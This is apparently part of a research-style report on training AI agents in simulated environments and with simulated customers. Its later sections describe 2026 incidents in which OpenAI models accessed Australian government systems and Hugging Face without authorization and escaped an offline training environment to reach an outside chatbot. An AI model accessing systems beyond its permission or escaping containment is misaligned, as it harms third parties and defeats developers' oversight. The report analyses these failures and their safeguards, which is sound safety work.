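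Given only three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state correctly 77% of the time in the household environment. After training on recorded interactions, two much smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, reached an accuracy of over 99% for household tasks, about 98.6% for the laboratory and about 70% for the puzzle stories.

Errors accumulate even at the higher accuracy figures. If errors are independent, a model that is 98.6% accurate per step would complete only 75% of 20-step runs without a mistake, and one that is 70% accurate would complete only 17% of five-step runs without one. But many mistakes do not affect the plan, as when the model puts a cup on the wrong shelf and the agent is looking for a spoon.

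The researchers therefore also tested plans. An agent worked out a sequence of actions in the model, and the researchers carried out the same actions in the original environment. The consistency ratio is

success rate of plans made in the model / success rate of direct interaction,

with both measured in the original environment. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time when it acts directly and 54% of the time with plans from the model, the ratio is 90%. In the more predictable environments the ratio was above 90%.

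On the shopping site the ratio averaged about 70%, so an agent with a 60% success rate would drop to 42%. The ratio varied widely between agents and was much lower for the weaker ones. A likely reason for the drop is that a language model can learn how a shop's pages work but not everything the shop sells. When it generates search results, it may include a jacket that does not exist, which the agent then plans to buy.

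When the researchers started the simulated runs from real observations, the ratio rose to nearly 100%, even with GPT-4o as the agent. The real pages supplied facts the model would otherwise have had to predict. Robotics researchers use a similar safeguard, starting short simulated rollouts from recorded scenes.

More data also helped on the shopping site, where accuracy was still improving at 70,000 recorded attempts, whereas in the household and laboratory environments it levelled off at about 20,000. A learned copy of a website would be most useful for a large, varied site, but such a site also needs the most recordings, which makes the copy less attractive.

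These results concern planning, and a policy that trains in the model for a long time could find errors in it that the tested plans did not exploit. DreamGym, which Zhaorun Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, trains agents in such a model. A language model reasons step by step about how the environment would respond, using similar recorded interactions as a guide. The system also generates new tasks that challenge the current policy.

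On tasks where ordinary reinforcement learning was practical but expensive, agents trained only on DreamGym's synthetic interactions did as well as agents trained in the original environments. On WebArena, where such training is difficult, DreamGym beat the other methods by more than 30%. Agents trained first in DreamGym and then in the original environment did better still, and needed far fewer interactions there than agents that skipped DreamGym.

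This is encouraging evidence that imagined practice can replace much of the interaction with an environment. However, WebArena is a set of copied websites, and the shopping site in the consistency test is a simplified imitation of a shop. Success in these tests therefore shows that one simulation can replace another. Neither test includes a live site that changes its prices or blocks the agent.

### Simulated users

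Many agents also have to deal with people. A customer service agent may need to ask for an order number, explain why a refund is impossible and wait while the customer looks for a receipt. Hiring people for tens of thousands of practice conversations would be expensive, so developers often use a language model to simulate the customer.

In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Preethi Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using retail tasks from a common test of customer service agents. Replacing one simulated customer with another changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulations understated how well agents did with people on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. They were also a poorer substitute for some groups than for others.

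Replacing the simulated customer changed the score by nine points, more than half the average gain from live practice in OpenWebRL. A developer who tests an agent with only one simulated customer could therefore mistake a quirk of that customer for progress. The study covers testing, but training could make the problem worse. If the simulated customer always has the order number ready, an agent earns no extra reward for learning to help someone who has lost it.

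### When training reaches other people's systems

OpenWebRL's agent is a small model with 13 browser commands. A company's most capable models, called frontier models, may also write and run their own programs, so they can do more damage if they go beyond their task.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed Australian government websites without authorization in June. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI had given an experimental model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and then got into non-public parts of a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

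The portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that process individual claims. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had accessed any patient's records. Its review found unauthorized access to systems at three other Australian government organizations.

OpenAI writes that the Australian incidents happened "during internal training and evaluation", so it is unclear whether the Medicare case arose in training. If it did, the scoring method would matter, because a judge that checked only whether the figure was correct would reward an agent as much for taking it from a private file as for finding it in a public report. A reward function has to include the limits on how an agent may get its answer, or training can reinforce breaches as well as correct answers.

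It is also worrying that, according to Anews, OpenAI identified the June activity only in mid-August, while reviewing earlier work after another incident. A safety driver could stop a car before it left the road, but nobody can watch tens of thousands of attempts as they happen, so most of the monitoring has to be automatic. Here it either missed the activity or did not lead anyone to act on it in time.

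The other incident, in July, is the best-known of these cases. It involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations of models with reduced safeguards, not during training. The models got into both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's.

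Business Standard reports that on 20 September, an agent training in a supposedly internet-free environment reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models.

The three cases are evidence that capable agents can cross boundaries their developers meant to enforce. They do not show how often this happens, because OpenAI has not said how many training and test runs it reviewed. A robot that falls usually damages its owner's property, but an agent on the internet can harm people who never agreed to take part in its training.

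### OpenAI's move to a stored web

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without internet access. The models practise on a large collection of stored and indexed web pages, which the company calls an "offline world". ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a post on X in which OpenAI says the models can still learn to browse, search and use applications there.

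OpenAI says that alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended), monitoring and the security of the internet are not yet good enough for live training. It intends to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not specify what those improvements would be. Outsiders therefore cannot tell when OpenAI has met its condition.

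According to OpenAI's post, the model that reached the internet on 20 September got out of the offline world, so the stored web was already in use before the incident, although some reports present it as a response. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October after strengthening the separation. A stored web reduces the need for an outside connection, but it cannot by itself guarantee that none exists.

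Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that new security controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. That figure predates the October announcement and does not cover building the stored web. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that the further step of physically disconnecting the data centres would be worth it for one company acting alone. He told Fortune that researchers would have to work at the data centres, and UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* repeats his remarks.

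### What stored pages cannot teach

A stored copy of the web is probably good enough for learning to look things up. The agent can practise choosing search terms, comparing sources and finding a figure in a long report. The copy may even be better than the live web for this, because the pages and the correct answers stay the same, so changes in the score come from the agent rather than the website.

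Stored pages are much less suited to actions. When a person submits a form, the website computes a reply from the person's entries and its own data. A flight search with 100 departure cities, 100 destinations and 300 dates has three million possible replies. A stored copy contains only the replies that somebody recorded, so it cannot show what would have happened after a different entry.

To practise bookings, messages or payments, the agent needs a program that produces new replies. That could be a hand-built copy, such as those in REAL, or a language model simulating the website. The results from the shopping site suggest combining stored pages, which supply the real products and prices, with a language model that generates only the response to the agent's action. OpenAI has not published enough about its applications to show whether it uses anything similar.

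A stored copy of a website contains nothing published after the copy was made. It also leaves out other people's behaviour, such as a customer taking the last room while the agent compares prices, or a seller answering a question or losing patience. A designer can simulate these events, but must first decide how often they happen and how people respond.

According to Engadget, OpenAI says that live access is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". The company has not published a comparison to support this, and UNN notes that nobody outside the company knows how well the stored web works compared with the open one. OpenWebRL shows that live practice can greatly improve a small agent, but not how much of that improvement stored pages could have produced.

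Agents trained offline will still act on the live web when customers use them. OpenAI's Dots, for example, browse websites and operate apps for their users. If an agent has practised only on stored pages, its first real order or booking is also its first trial on a system that can change in response to its actions. Like the first real trial of a robot policy trained only from a log, this one needs protections, such as a spending limit or a person who approves each payment.
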